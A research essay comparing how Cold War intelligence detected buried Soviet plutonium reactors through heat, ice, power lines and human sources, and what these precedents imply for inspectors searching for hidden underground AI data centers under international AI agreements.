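Landsat 5 had been in orbit for eight years by the time of the 1992 closures, so its archive could hold winter thermal images of the Yenisei from both before and after them. No published comparison of such images has turned up, but the method is well established. *Monitoring thermal pollution in rivers downstream of dams* (Ling, Foody and colleagues, 2017) used Landsat 7 thermal images to track temperature changes caused by dams.

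Averages of river gauge readings over several years before and after 1992 might also have revealed the reactors, but a single pair of readings could not have. Shaparev's summer data come from gauges 40 and 124 kilometres below the dam, the first upstream of the plant and the second downstream. On 3 July 2016, long after the reactors had closed, the water was 1.6 to 2 °C warmer at the downstream gauge, mostly because of sunshine and warm air. At that day's flow, AD and ADE-1 would have added only 0.3 °C. Zavoruev and colleagues also found irregular swings of up to 8 °C in late summer and autumn.

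A search for the reactors' effect on the river could start with the gauge records used by Shiklomanov and colleagues. These cover 12 stations from 1950 to 2018, a period that includes every reactor start-up and closure. The study examined the effects of climate and reservoirs, and does not report a test for the reactors. In July and August, it found significant changes in water temperature only at gauges affected by reservoirs.

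Scientists did compare the river's radioactivity before and after the once-through reactors closed. *Transference of radionuclides in the Yenisej river*, another paper from Typhoon, estimates that the caesium-137 in about 600 kilometres of riverbed fell by half every 3.6 years. The reactors' heat would have disappeared much faster, because the last warm water, moving at about 4 kilometres an hour, would have travelled 250 kilometres in under three days.

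Radioactivity in the water is also an unreliable substitute for temperature. Waters and colleagues report that the plant's releases of sodium-24 fell by 85 percent between 1993 and 1994, although ADE-2 was the only reactor running in both years. Its heat output cannot have fallen by nearly as much, since it was still supplying the town. The tracers can show where the water went, but not how much heat it carried.

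When ADE-2 closed in April 2010, it was probably releasing too little heat for its closure to have a visible effect on the ice. The climate and another dam were also changing the river. The Aerospace Information Research Institute's *Study Reveals Significant Decline in River Ice Coverage on Yenisei River* (2024) describes a satellite record of the basin from 2002 to 2021. Winter ice declined in 83 percent of the areas examined, though the decline was statistically significant in only 22 percent. Differences in air temperature accounted for nearly half of the change.

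The researchers also found much less ice below the new Boguchany dam on the Angara, which joins the Yenisei about 250 kilometres below the plant. Closing ADE-2 should have slightly increased the ice, but a warming climate would have reduced it and could easily have hidden the effect. So even a careful before-and-after comparison that found no change in 2010 would reveal very little about how the much larger reactors affected the river in the 1960s.

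## What foreign intelligence saw at the Soviet site

Before building their first plutonium plant, Soviet planners worried that its waste heat would give it away. On 14 November 1945 Igor Kurchatov wrote to Lavrenty Beria, the security chief who oversaw the atomic project, about where to put the plant, which became Mayak. In the letter, quoted in Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, Kurchatov expected the water in the plant's cooling towers to reach about 80 °C. He wrote that the towers would produce large amounts of steam, especially in winter, and that this would "compromise the concealment" of the plant.

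Kurchatov urged Beria to move the plant from its proposed site near the Ufa river to Lake Kyzyltash, where it could use lake water instead of cooling towers. The main objection was that enemy pilots could navigate by the lake. Kurchatov replied that this small part of the Urals had many lakes of similar shape. The site was moved, and Bukharin considers secrecy the main reason.

The argument was only partly right. Mayak's first reactor was designed to produce 100 MWt, and cooling towers would have turned that heat into about 3,500 tonnes of vapour a day, all rising from one spot. A lake loses heat over a wide area, partly by radiation and by warming the air, so it makes less vapour and spreads it out. But in winter the same heat would have kept about a quarter of a square kilometre of the lake free of ice, at the rate of heat loss estimated for the Yenisei. Kurchatov does not mention ice in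 the passage Bukharin quotes.

He was planning against aircraft, but very few flew over the plant. According to Bukharin, the first in almost 15 years was the American U-2 spy plane that Soviet forces shot down shortly afterwards, on 1 May 1960 (his article misprints the year as 1961). Landsat satellite images from the 1980s do show the warm water on the lake.

No published document shows whether Soviet planners applied the same reasoning to Krasnoyarsk-26. Cooling the reactors with the Yenisei avoided the need for towers, but a large, cold river was also a very good coolant.

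### How the Americans found Krasnoyarsk-26

The Soviet state left the closed cities off maps, banned flights over the main nuclear plants and tried to keep the builders from talking. Bukharin writes that more than 27,000 prisoners were working at Krasnoyarsk-26 in 1953. The security service avoided sending prisoners to nuclear sites if their sentences would end within three years, and it moved those who had worked there to remote camps at Vorkuta afterwards. Soldiers who worked on construction had to sign a promise to keep silent for 25 years.

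Even so, a project of this size was hard to hide. In *Mission to Birch Woods*, Lowenhaupt describes how the CIA pieced together what it knew. He was an analyst in the agency's Office of Scientific Intelligence and prepared the target lists for the U-2 flights of August 1957.

The Soviet authorities had closed Krasnoyarsk to foreigners by 1948. In early 1951 a defector code-named Icarus correctly reported that many trainloads of mining equipment had gone there the year before. The equipment came from Wismut, the Soviet uranium mining company in East Germany, so Icarus wrongly concluded that the new enterprise would mine uranium.

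The next clue came from a list of administrative centres that the Soviet interior ministry published every year. By 1952 the list no longer included any centre between the Trans-Siberian Railway and the meeting point of the Yenisei and Kan rivers. The deletions must have been meant to hide the area, but anyone who compared the list with an earlier edition could see roughly where it was.

A German prisoner of war who had worked in construction at the site for several years then returned to West Germany. He had heard of many kilometres of concrete-lined tunnels. This was hearsay, but it described the site much more accurately than "uranium mine" did.

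In early 1957 the Americans recovered a balloon from the Aleutian Islands, off Alaska. It was part of Genetrix, a programme that sent camera balloons drifting across the Soviet Union. The balloon's photographs showed a new city with apartment houses, laboratories, warehouses and machine shops, next to what looked like a vast mine. American analysts named the site Dodonovo, after an old village nearby. Lowenhaupt writes that they thought the installation might be underground and expected sharper photographs to reveal its purpose.

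On 27 May 1957 an interagency committee made the atomic sites near Krasnoyarsk and Tomsk and the nuclear test site near Semipalatinsk prime targets for the U-2. The aircraft's best photographs covered a strip only 8 kilometres wide, so the planners had to know in advance where to send it. They had a good location for Dodonovo, but heavy cloud hid the site during the flight that August.

All of this happened before the first reactor, AD, started on 25 August 1958, so the Americans found the site without the help of reactor heat. They found it through the construction, the people who had worked on it and the clumsy way officials removed it from the record.

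One early report did mention heat. Burr (2018), in *CIA Debriefed Soviet H-Bomb Eye-Witness in 1957*, summarises a CIA interview with a source who had been at the underground plant. The source described eight watchtowers, sweating workers and a "tremendous heat" that rose from the lift shaft all day. Some people there were convinced it was an atomic plant, although the guards had orders not to speculate.

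They were right about the plant, but the heat cannot have come from a reactor, because Burr places the source there in mid-1957, a year before AD started. Setting concrete, machinery or ordinary heating could have warmed the shaft. Photo interpreters later identified a heating plant, possibly under construction in 1956, with steam lines running to one of the tunnel entrances. If the heating plant was working by 1957, the builders were piping heat into the mountain.

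### What photo interpreters identified

The most detailed declassified description of the site is the National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Dodonovo Atomic Energy Complex* (1970). It covers the residential and industrial area, a strip of low ground about 16 kilometres long and 2 kilometres wide beside the Yenisei. The center's interpreters identified housing, a river port, a sawmill, a concrete plant and a base that supported underground construction.

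They also traced several connections to the underground area:

| Feature | Connection | Date of construction |
|---|---|---|
| Main substation | Distributed power from the Krasnoyarsk grid, including to the underground area | Probably under way in 1956 |
| Smaller substation | Two 35-kilovolt lines to the underground area | Not given |
| Heating plant 1 | Steam lines to the southern railway adit | Possibly under way in 1956 |
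| Heating plant 2 | Steam lines to the utility adits | 1962–63 |

The second heating plant went up at the same time as a steam plant in the operational area, where the reactors were. Both were built just before ADE-2, the reactor that heated the town, started up. The interpreters described the steam lines as running from the heating plants to the adits, as if all the heat went into the mountain. Once ADE-2 was heating the town, some heat must have come out, possibly through the same pipes, but a photograph would not show which way it was flowing.

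The power lines were also a poor guide to the reactors' size, because a reactor's heat comes from its fuel, not from the electricity supplied to it. Two 35-kilovolt lines can carry perhaps 20 to 30 megawatts between them, less than one percent of the heat from AD and ADE-1 at full power. The lines were evidence of a large installation inside the rock with pumps, fans and lights, but a big underground factory could have needed as much power.

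The interpreters could not tell what was made in two walled sections of an "unidentified industry" in the town, even though the buildings were in plain view. They noted the size of the buildings, the rail spurs, the security gates, a cooling tower and the railway wagons going in and out, including round-roofed ones about 21 metres long. The industry may have been the town's missile and satellite works.

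The interpreters mention water only when describing the wells, treatment plants and pipeline that supplied the town. They do not mention a cooling-water intake, a warm discharge or ice on the river, which is unsurprising because the reactors' outfalls were outside the area they were describing.

Other analysts were looking at the operational area. The CIA's *Photographic Enlargements of the Dodonovo Atomic Energy Complex, USSR* (1965) is a one-page memo that accompanied a twentyfold enlargement of the "Northern Operational Area" for the agency's Nuclear Energy Division. The released copy does not include the picture. The 1970 study cites a top-secret inventory of the whole complex from July 1969. Neither that inventory nor a companion study of the operational area seems to have been published.

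### From finding the site to knowing what it made

Several years passed between the discovery of Dodonovo and its identification as a plutonium plant. *The Soviet Nuclear Program* summarises an American estimate with figures for mid-1961, probably the CIA's *The Soviet Atomic Energy Program (NIE 11-2-61)* (1961). The estimate lists two major plutonium sites, one near Kyshtym in the Urals (Mayak) and one north of Tomsk. According to the estimate, there might be others, but there was too little evidence to confirm them. The AD reactor had been running for almost three years by mid-1961.

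Bukharin, drawing on the 1965 national estimate, writes that American intelligence had by then correctly identified all the Soviet centres that produced plutonium or enriched uranium. He does not explain what settled the question at Dodonovo. Photographs are the most likely answer, since American spy satellites began returning film in August 1960.

Analysts often knew about a site before they understood it. They knew of the closed city of Lesnoy by 1959 but learned what it did only later. For Tomsk, they had a fur hat that a former resident had worn there, with traces of slightly enriched uranium on the outside. Tests found no plutonium or radioactive iodine, so Lowenhaupt thought the evidence weighed against a reactor and listed the target as an enrichment plant. The U-2 photographs of 21 August 1957 showed that the site had both. One reactor was already running, but the interpreters' first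 report described only two reactors, one apparently in the last stage of construction.

Electricity was a useful clue to an enrichment plant. Gaseous diffusion takes an enormous amount of power because pumps must force uranium gas through thousands of barriers. Lowenhaupt judged the diffusion plant at Tomsk to be about one-sixth the size of the American plant at Oak Ridge, which drew about 2,000 megawatts. That would imply a demand of roughly 330 megawatts at Tomsk, where a power station with an estimated capacity of 400 megawatts stood next to the plant.

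By 1965 the Americans had used photographs and studies of the grid to get fairly accurate figures for the power entering the Soviet diffusion plants. They were much less sure how much enriched uranium the plants produced, because they did not know how efficient the plants were. In 1964 they also thought significant production by centrifuges unlikely, but the Soviet Union completed an industrial centrifuge plant at Novouralsk that year. Centrifuges need only a few percent as much electricity as gaseous diffusion for the same output, so the new plant would have had little effect on the power supply.

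The Americans estimated total Soviet plutonium production from krypton-85, a radioactive gas that escapes when a plant dissolves used reactor fuel. They measured the amount in the atmosphere and subtracted what other countries had released. *A First Look at the Soviet Bomb Complex*, a 1991 article by Cochran and Norris, uses this method to reach a best estimate of 115 tonnes of Soviet weapons plutonium. The method also works for fuel from a buried reactor, but it gives a total for the whole country, so it cannot show how much came from Krasnoyarsk-26.

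Cochran and Norris also report that a composite of Landsat images from 1989 showed two streams of warm water entering the Yenisei. The reactors were not visible, so the pair concluded that they were underground. The composite supports the estimate in the previous section that Landsat 5 could have detected the discharge. The two streams also match the two outfalls that Cochran and Norris described a year later, one for AD and ADE-1 and one for ADE-2.

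The warm water did not show what kind of reactor was heating it. In the 1991 article, Cochran and Norris believed that all three reactors were heavy-water reactors, probably used to make tritium for weapons. All three were actually graphite reactors that made plutonium. The number of streams was also misleading, because the three reactors produced only two. Cochran and Norris knew from other reports that there were three reactors, but someone with only the image might have guessed two.

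They were working from published sources, and government analysts may have known more. Still, they made the mistake more than thirty years after the AD reactor started, when the Soviet press had begun to write about the nuclear complex.

### Measuring a surface reactor at Tomsk-7

At Tomsk-7 the reactors stood above ground, and analysts could estimate how much heat one of them shed. In September 1958, at a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva, the Soviet delegation announced a new atomic power station "somewhere in Siberia" and showed a film about it, which helped the analysts. Lowenhaupt's *Somewhere in Siberia* describes how the CIA matched the film to the U-2 photographs of Tomsk. The reactor was almost certainly EI-2.

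The Soviet delegates said the reactor turned 22 percent of its heat into 100 megawatts of electricity. At that efficiency, it would have produced about 455 megawatts of heat and released about 355 of them as waste. To check this, Lowenhaupt and his colleagues estimated how much heat the cooling towers shed.

They looked to a coal-fired power station in Tomsk, which had towers of similar size. From Russian technical literature, they worked out that each Tomsk tower shed 200 to 220 megawatts of heat. They then needed to know how many towers were in use at the reactor.

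The towers were surprisingly hard to count. The 1957 photographs showed six under construction, presumably three for each of two reactors. Scientists who saw the film in Geneva reported anything from two to five. Lowenhaupt went to the last showing and counted four. He took one to be a spare, since the reactor had three turbines. The table shows how much the count mattered, assuming 100 megawatts of electricity and no discharge of hot water.

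| Towers in use | Heat shed (MW) | Reactor heat (MW) | Share turned into electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400–440 | 500–540 | 19–20% |
| 3 | 600–660 | 700–760 | 13–14% |
| 4 | 800–880 | 900–980 | 10–11% |
| 5 | 1,000–1,100 | 1,100–1,200 | 8–9% |

The turbines provided a separate check. Charles Reeves, a colleague who collected Russian books on power stations, found a picture of the same model in a Soviet engineering journal. Each turbine took 298 tonnes of steam an hour at about 108 °C and produced 32 megawatts. Condensing that steam would release roughly 180 megawatts of waste heat per turbine, slightly less than one tower could handle, so it made sense to have three towers for three turbines.

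The steam temperature also cast doubt on the Soviet efficiency figure of 22 percent. Even a perfect engine running between steam at 108 °C and a condenser at 30 °C could convert only about 20 percent of the heat into work. The CIA settled on 14 percent for the real plant, which implied a reactor of about 700 MWt.

The tower method estimated how much heat each tower was built to shed, with a range of only 10 percent, but it could not show how much a tower was shedding on a given day. Wrongly treating the fourth tower as a spare would have caused a larger error, leaving out about 200 megawatts.

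The largest uncertainty came from a discharge line that the U-2 photographs showed leading from the reactor's main pumphouse. With this line, the plant could run in two ways, and the towers would shed the same 600 megawatts in both.

In a closed loop, water left the steam generators near boiling point and returned to the reactor. The operators could instead feed the reactor cold water and discharge it after it passed through the steam generators. Lowenhaupt gives the flow as 42,000 gallons, evidently per minute, which is about 2.65 cubic metres per second. Warming that flow by one degree Celsius takes 11 megawatts.

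A reconstruction of the water temperatures reproduces both of the CIA's figures for the reactor's power, 700 and 1,700 MWt. Water returning to the reactor at 100 °C and leaving at 163 °C would carry off 700 megawatts. If the water entered at 10 °C instead, the reactor would have to produce 1,700 megawatts to heat it to 163 °C. The extra 1,000 megawatts would leave through the discharge line in near-boiling water.

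The difference greatly affected how many bombs the plutonium could supply. At Diakov's production rate, a 700 MWt reactor makes about 0.6 kilograms of plutonium per day at full power, and a 1,700 MWt reactor makes about 1.5. Measuring the flow and temperature of the discharged water could have settled the question, but Lowenhaupt describes no attempt to do this.

Diakov's later history suggests that the analysts understood the plant well. EI-2 did run both ways in 1958, and its eventual power of 1,200 MWt was about 70 percent above the CIA's lower estimate and 30 percent below its higher one. The comparison is rough because EI-2's power rose over time. Lowenhaupt claimed "very great precision" for the whole analysis, which seems fair for the steam plant but not for the reactor's power.

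The analysts also had far more evidence than they had for Krasnoyarsk-26. From stills of the film, Frank McKeon, a colleague of Lowenhaupt's, counted 2,100 positions for fuel rods and read the height of the core off a gauge in the control room. Photo interpreters used the interior pictures to calculate that the reactor building was 89 feet wide, exactly what they had measured from the air.

None of this was possible for reactors that were inside a mountain and used a river instead of cooling towers. Measuring the warm water would have been the equivalent of counting towers.

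### Warm water and ice in the declassified record

American officials knew that cooling water could be informative about a nuclear plant. On 28 August 1957 General Charles Cabell, the CIA's deputy director, briefed the Joint Chiefs of Staff on what photographs of a reactor or an enrichment plant could reveal. His list, which Lowenhaupt quotes, includes "electric power consumption" and "cooling water consumption".

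No known declassified document shows that anyone used warm water or gaps in the ice to detect the buried reactors or measure their power. Lowenhaupt mentions neither in his account of the site's discovery. Bukharin credits overhead photographs with identifying the Soviet production centres, but does not say that heat played a part. The warm streams in the Landsat images are the only published sighting of the reactors' heat from above, and a civilian satellite took those images long after the site's location was known.

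This absence is weak evidence, because much of the record is missing. Censors removed most of the dates from the 1970 study and withheld at least one page. The 1965 enlargement and the 1969 inventory, which covered the parts of the site most likely to show an intake or an outfall, are not available.

The timing makes it plausible that someone noticed the open water in the ice. The Americans identified Dodonovo as a plutonium site between 1961 and 1965. In those winters the Yenisei still froze upstream of the plant, and the reactors should have kept several square kilometres open downstream. The 1961 estimate is only weak evidence against this, because at most one winter of satellite photographs was available by then, and cloud and the low winter sun would have spoiled many of them.

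An analyst who found such a gap could have estimated the reactors' power by reversing the previous section's ice calculation. At −20 °C, a gap of 10 square kilometres would imply about 4,000 megawatts, or between 2,800 and 7,500 across that section's range of heat losses. This estimate is about as uncertain as the CIA's choice between 700 and 1,700 MWt at Tomsk-7. The analyst would also have needed to know the recent weather and be sure that nothing else was keeping the water open.

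After 1967 the Krasnoyarsk dam made that second condition impossible to meet. NASA's *Breaks in Ice on the Volga River* (2004) illustrates the problem with a satellite image. On 29 January 2004 the Volga had two large areas of dark, open water surrounded by ice and snow, one caused by a nuclear power station and the other by a hydroelectric dam. Both were easy to see from orbit, but an analyst would have needed to know what stood on the bank to tell them apart.

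The July 1969 inventory of Dodonovo listed the buildings and physical features of the entire complex, so it might still show how American interpreters assessed the Yenisei. They recorded garden plots, greenhouses and a single cooling tower in the town, so they are unlikely to have overlooked a large outfall on the riverbank.

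## What carries over to an underground data center

A large outfall would also be a clue to a hidden data center, but recent proposals for verifying AI agreements give heat a small role and rely more on tracking chips, watching power supplies and talking to people.

### What inspectors would have to find

In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues list the absence of hidden AI data centers as one of four things states would need to verify. Three of their six "layers" of verification depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They treat satellite images as a less robust supplement.

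Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expect that without cooperation, states will learn only the broad outlines of each other's computing and power infrastructure. They also assume that developers will be able to train one AI model across many sites with little loss of efficiency, so an agreement would have to cover small data centers as well as large ones.

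*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the strictest threshold. Its draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require monitoring for any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Researchers measure other chips in "H100-equivalents".

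*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares this treaty with seven other proposals. Two of them, one by Miotti and colleagues and one by Aguirre, limit computing speed. The table converts these limits to heat using the estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts. The conversion assumes that an H100 performs 2 × 10^15 operations per second, its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. The chip is slower at higher precision, so the same limits would allow more chips and more heat.

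| Limit | H100-equivalents | Heat (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues: monitoring required | 16 | 0.02 |
| Miotti and colleagues: licence required | 50 | 0.06 |
| Aguirre: licence required | 500 | 0.6 |
| Miotti and colleagues: banned | 5,000 | 6 |
| Koopmanschap and Barten: satellites still reliable | 10,000 | 12 |
| Aguirre: banned | 50,000 | 60 |
| Koopmanschap and Barten: deliberate concealment still possible | 100,000 | 120 |

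Sixteen H100s release about as much heat as a domestic boiler, so a search for heat could not enforce the strictest limit. Even the figure of 10,000 for satellites is of little use underground, because it comes from a single study of ordinary buildings. In that study, an image classifier found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that the large ones stand out because their cooling equipment would look out of place on most buildings of that size.

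The limits also affect how long the heat would last. At half their peak speed, 20,000 H100-equivalents reach 10^24 operations in about 14 hours. The proposals by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre would allow training runs of up to 10^27 operations, which would take the same chips more than a year and a half. A search for warm water is much more likely to detect the longer run.

### The three sites on a data center's scale

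The research group Epoch AI ranks sites by IT power, the capacity available to the computing hardware alone, in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), and gives their computing capacity in H100-equivalents. In November 2026 the largest was Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle in Indiana, with about 1,037 megawatts and 818,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 in Memphis was second, with 946 megawatts and 1,112,000 H100-equivalents, and OpenAI Stargate Abilene in Texas was third, with 824 megawatts and 1,019,000. These sites have roughly 800 to 1,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power.

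Cooling and other equipment also use electricity. Across the 96 sites Epoch AI covers, total capacity is 1.3 times the IT power, so each megawatt of heat corresponds to about 600 to 950 H100-equivalents. The table uses this range for the reactors. For the three data centers, it multiplies IT power by Epoch AI's usual factors, 1.2 for Amazon and 1.4 for the others.

| Site | Heat to remove (MW) | H100-equivalents |
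|---|---|---|
| Halden in 2007 | 18 | 11,000–17,000 |
| Lucens at full power | 22 | 13,000–21,000 |
| ADE-2, average in its last years | 900 | 550,000–860,000 |
| AD and ADE-1 at full power | 4,000 | 2.4–3.8 million |
| Stargate Abilene | 1,150 | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle | 1,240 | 818,000 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,320 | 1,112,000 |

In heat output, Halden and Lucens are therefore comparable to a data center of 20 to 30 megawatts, and Zheleznogorsk to one of several gigawatts. At full capacity, each of the three largest campuses would release more than half as much heat as one Soviet reactor. Their average heat output is lower, because data centers typically draw 60 to 80 percent of their capacity. The largest campus now planned, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should have 2,263 megawatts of IT power in 2028 and would release more heat than one Soviet reactor but less than two.

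The number of physical chips is smaller than the number of H100-equivalents. A B200, a newer Nvidia chip, uses about 1.2 kilowatts itself, or 2.1 kilowatts including its share of the power used by the servers and network. A data center with 250 megawatts of total power could run about 92,000 B200s, which do the work of about 230,000 H100s.

### Water for 25, 250 and 1,000 megawatts

The next table shows how much river water a data center would need for once-through cooling if the cooling water warmed by 10 °C. The last three columns show how much a small, medium or very large river would warm once the heat had mixed through all of it. The small river has the average flow of the Tista at Halden (22 cubic metres per second), the medium one carries 300, and the very large one has the Yenisei's average flow since the dam (about 2,750).

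| Heat | H100-equivalents | Water needed (m³/s) | Small river | Medium river | Very large river |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 MW | 15,000–24,000 | 0.6 | 0.3 °C | 0.02 °C | 0.002 °C |
| 250 MW | 150,000–240,000 | 6 | 2.7 °C | 0.2 °C | 0.02 °C |
| 1,000 MW | 610,000–950,000 | 24 | Not enough water | 0.8 °C | 0.09 °C |

A 250-megawatt hall needs as much water as a 2,000 MWt plutonium reactor whose cooling water warmed by 80 °C. The reactor produced eight times as much heat, but each cubic metre of water carried away eight times as much:

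250 / 10 = 2,000 / 80

The water could leave AD and ADE-1 close to boiling because the fuel was even hotter. Chips slow down or fail when the silicon reaches roughly 100 °C, and the water must stay well below the chip's temperature to draw heat from it. An inspector should therefore expect a data center to have a much larger water intake than a plutonium reactor with the same heat output.

Some data centers circulate even more water than the table suggests. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a Google building in Omaha with a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts and, according to a permit, a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute (9.1 cubic metres per second). Removing that much heat would warm the water by only 5.5 °C. The water circulates through cooling towers instead of returning to a river, so the site needs to replace only what evaporates, about 80 litres per second at full load. An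 inspector would therefore look for the towers and their vapour instead of a large intake.

The 250-megawatt hall would warm the medium river by 0.2 °C, which sunshine or a tributary could also do. In the very large river, the warming from even 1,000 megawatts would be indistinguishable from ordinary variations. Close to the outfall, however, the water would be up to 10 °C warmer than the rest of the river, whatever its size.

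Gaps in ice can reveal much smaller amounts of heat. At an air temperature of −20 °C and the heat loss estimated for the Yenisei, 25 megawatts could keep about 6 hectares of water open, 250 megawatts about 60 hectares and 1,000 megawatts about 250 hectares. The area would be smaller if the heat spread thinly under the ice. A gap of 6 hectares would be easy to see in a free satellite image, but other sources can cause one that size. For example, the treated sewage of a city of 250,000 people releases about 25 megawatts if it enters a freezing river at 10 °C.

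The sea is harder to search. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) calculates whether a satellite could detect 150 to 200 megawatts of heat released on the seabed. In most coastal currents, the surface would warm by less than the natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5 °C. In calm, lake-like water, the rise could be 0.7 °C, or 2.4 °C if the heat stayed in the top 10 metres.

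They contrast this with a Korean nuclear plant of about 5,900 megawatts, whose plume satellites tracked for up to 100 kilometres. The data center would be even harder to detect than this comparison suggests, because 5,900 megawatts is the plant's electrical output. The plant probably released about 12,000 megawatts of heat, at least 60 times as much as the data center, and released it at the surface.

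### Where a data center differs from a reactor

An underground data center releases no radioactive tracer, which makes it harder to detect. Sodium-24 showed where the Zheleznogorsk discharge went, and krypton-85 in the atmosphere helped the Americans estimate Soviet plutonium production. Warm water from computers is much like warm water from a factory. An inspector can measure how much heat the water carries, but has to follow the pipe back to learn what produced the heat.

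The lack of decay heat also favours the operator. Chips stop producing heat as soon as they lose power, so an outfall could be cold by the time inspectors arrived for an announced visit.

The surrounding rock would cool much more slowly. If a hall had been 20 °C warmer than the rock for a year, granite 6 metres behind the wall would be about 10 °C warmer than normal, and it would stay measurably warm for weeks. Inspectors inside the mountain could drill into the wall and measure the rock's temperature even if the operator had removed the computers. They would learn that something had heated the hall for a long time, but not what.

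Of the differences between a data center and a reactor, the data center's dependence on electricity helps detection most. The power lines at Dodonovo were a poor guide to the reactors' heat. If the mountain had held only computers running on those lines, it could have released no more than 20 to 30 megawatts of heat, the most the lines could carry. A 250-megawatt hall would need lines with about ten times that capacity.

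An on-site generator would remove the need for a large power line, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that it would keep the load out of a utility's records. But it would add to the heat the site must remove. To supply 250 megawatts of electricity, a gas plant that is 40 percent efficient would burn 625 megawatts of fuel, or about 1.5 million cubic metres of gas a day, and all 625 megawatts would leave the site as heat. A reactor that is 33 percent efficient would have to produce about 750 megawatts of heat, and its fuel would generate decay heat and contain radioactive material, as it did at the three underground reactors.

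Operators can cut a data center's load within minutes and restore it almost as fast. If an inspector has only occasional satellite images, one thermal image showing no heat would not rule out a data center. But frequent interruptions would be expensive. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost at about $30 billion per gigawatt of total power, so a 250-megawatt hall costs about $7.5 billion. If the equipment lasts five years, each idle day wastes about $4 million.

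An inspector with continuous measurements could use the same interruptions to match a power line to an outfall. If the line's load and the outfall's temperature repeatedly fell and rose together, the two would very probably belong to the same site.

Splitting the work among several sites mostly makes it harder to detect. Scher and Thiergart describe 20 data centers with 5,000 H100s each that together carry out one large training run. Each site would need about 6 megawatts of power and, if the cooling water warmed by 10 °C, 0.14 cubic metres of water per second. They argue that if the split made the run 30 percent more expensive, a state that wanted to break an agreement could easily afford it. This is one reason they favor tracking chips instead of relying on searches for data centers.

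But each additional site gives inspectors another chance to discover the operation. If they had an 11 percent chance of finding each of 20 small sites, and the chances were independent, they would have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one. Splitting a site with a 90 percent chance of discovery into 20 therefore reduces the risk only if each small site has less than an 11 percent chance of being found. That seems likely if inspectors search for the heat from 6-megawatt sites. It is less clear if they rely on human sources, because more sites need more builders, technicians and deliveries.

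Heat is also a much weaker guide to output for computers than for reactors. A reactor's plutonium output depends closely on its heat, and better engineering would not have changed that much. Scher and Thiergart report that chips do about 1.6 times as much computing per watt each year, so work that takes 250 megawatts in 2026 would take about 24 in 2031. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* shows the same trend at a single site, which has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts of IT power and should have 904,000 on 395 megawatts in 2028. An inspector who measured the heat from a hidden site would need to know the type of chip to estimate its computing capacity, and a limit based on heat would soon be out of date.

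### Two readings of the precedents

The three reactor sites can support both the optimistic view that heat always leaves a trace for an inspector who looks in the right place, and the view that a large enough heat sink makes the trace ambiguous.

Lucens fits the optimistic view best. Its 22 megawatts would have warmed the Broye by about 1 °C at the river's estimated average flow, and few other sources nearby could have produced that much heat. This is a calculation, so it shows that there should have been a trace, but not that an inspector would have found it.

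At Halden the heat sink did not have to be large, because the reactor's heat blended in with the mill's. The optimistic view that waste heat reveals an underground site is still correct in a narrow sense, because a steam pipe ran out of the hillside. But someone had to be close enough to trace the pipe and have a reason to do so.

The evidence from Zheleznogorsk supports each view, depending on the distance from the outfalls. Near the outfalls, Landsat images showed two warm streams even after the dam was running. Further downstream, the heat had mixed into the river and was hard to detect, and the dam was a better explanation for the open water. Before the dam, the reactors should have caused a gap in the ice, but this remains unconfirmed.

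Heat is probably easy to find near where it leaves the mountain, but it soon becomes ambiguous farther away. Looking for heat is therefore better for checking a suspected site than for searching a whole country. The CIA found Krasnoyarsk-26 through construction and human sources before the first reactor started, which is consistent with this.

These cases cannot show how often a search for heat would succeed. Norway and Switzerland announced their reactors, and the Americans already knew about the Soviet site when the known thermal images of it were taken. The comparison also leaves out any buried plant that nobody found, which probably makes detection look easier than it is.

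### What an inspector would combine

Epoch AI identifies data centers in satellite images by their cooling equipment, backup generators and substations, then estimates their power from the number and size of the cooling units. As with the cooling towers at Tomsk-7, this gives the equipment's capacity, not the heat it removes on a given day. Thermal images can help show how much heat is being removed. SatVu has published a thermal image with 3.5-metre resolution that shows cooling systems and substations operating at a bitcoin data center in Texas.

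Even above ground, this work finds only part of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI's catalogue covers about 46 percent of it, with a range of 30 to 79 percent. The catalogue concentrates on the largest sites, and most of the remainder is probably in smaller data centers that nobody is hiding. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats images as one of several methods for monitoring an agreement.

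At an underground site, the inspector would look for the same functions at the tunnel mouth, on the riverbank and along the power line. The table gives rough figures for 250 megawatts.

| Evidence | What the site would need | Innocent explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | About 400,000 m³ of excavated space | Mine, road tunnel, hydropower station |
| Power supply | 250 MW from the grid, or 625 MW of gas | Smelter, paper mill, bitcoin data center |
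| Water intake | 6 m³/s, as much as the tap water of two million people | Power station, factory |
| Heat | Water 10 °C warmer at the outfall, or up to 0.6 km² of open water at −20 °C | Dam, factory, sewage works |
| Human sources | Many builders and technicians, with about 100 interruptions a day to investigate | Few, if a witness has seen the chips |

The excavation figure is based on halls 8 metres high and on Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate that 10 megawatts of H100s fit in about 2,000 square metres. Newer, denser equipment could make it several times smaller. Even so, computers take up much more space than a reactor. The Halden reactor produced up to 25 megawatts in a cavern of 4,500 cubic metres, about a ninth of the space a data center of the same power would need on these assumptions. The waste rock is therefore good evidence for an inspector who has photographs from before and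 during construction, but it is of no use if the halls already existed, for example in an old mine.

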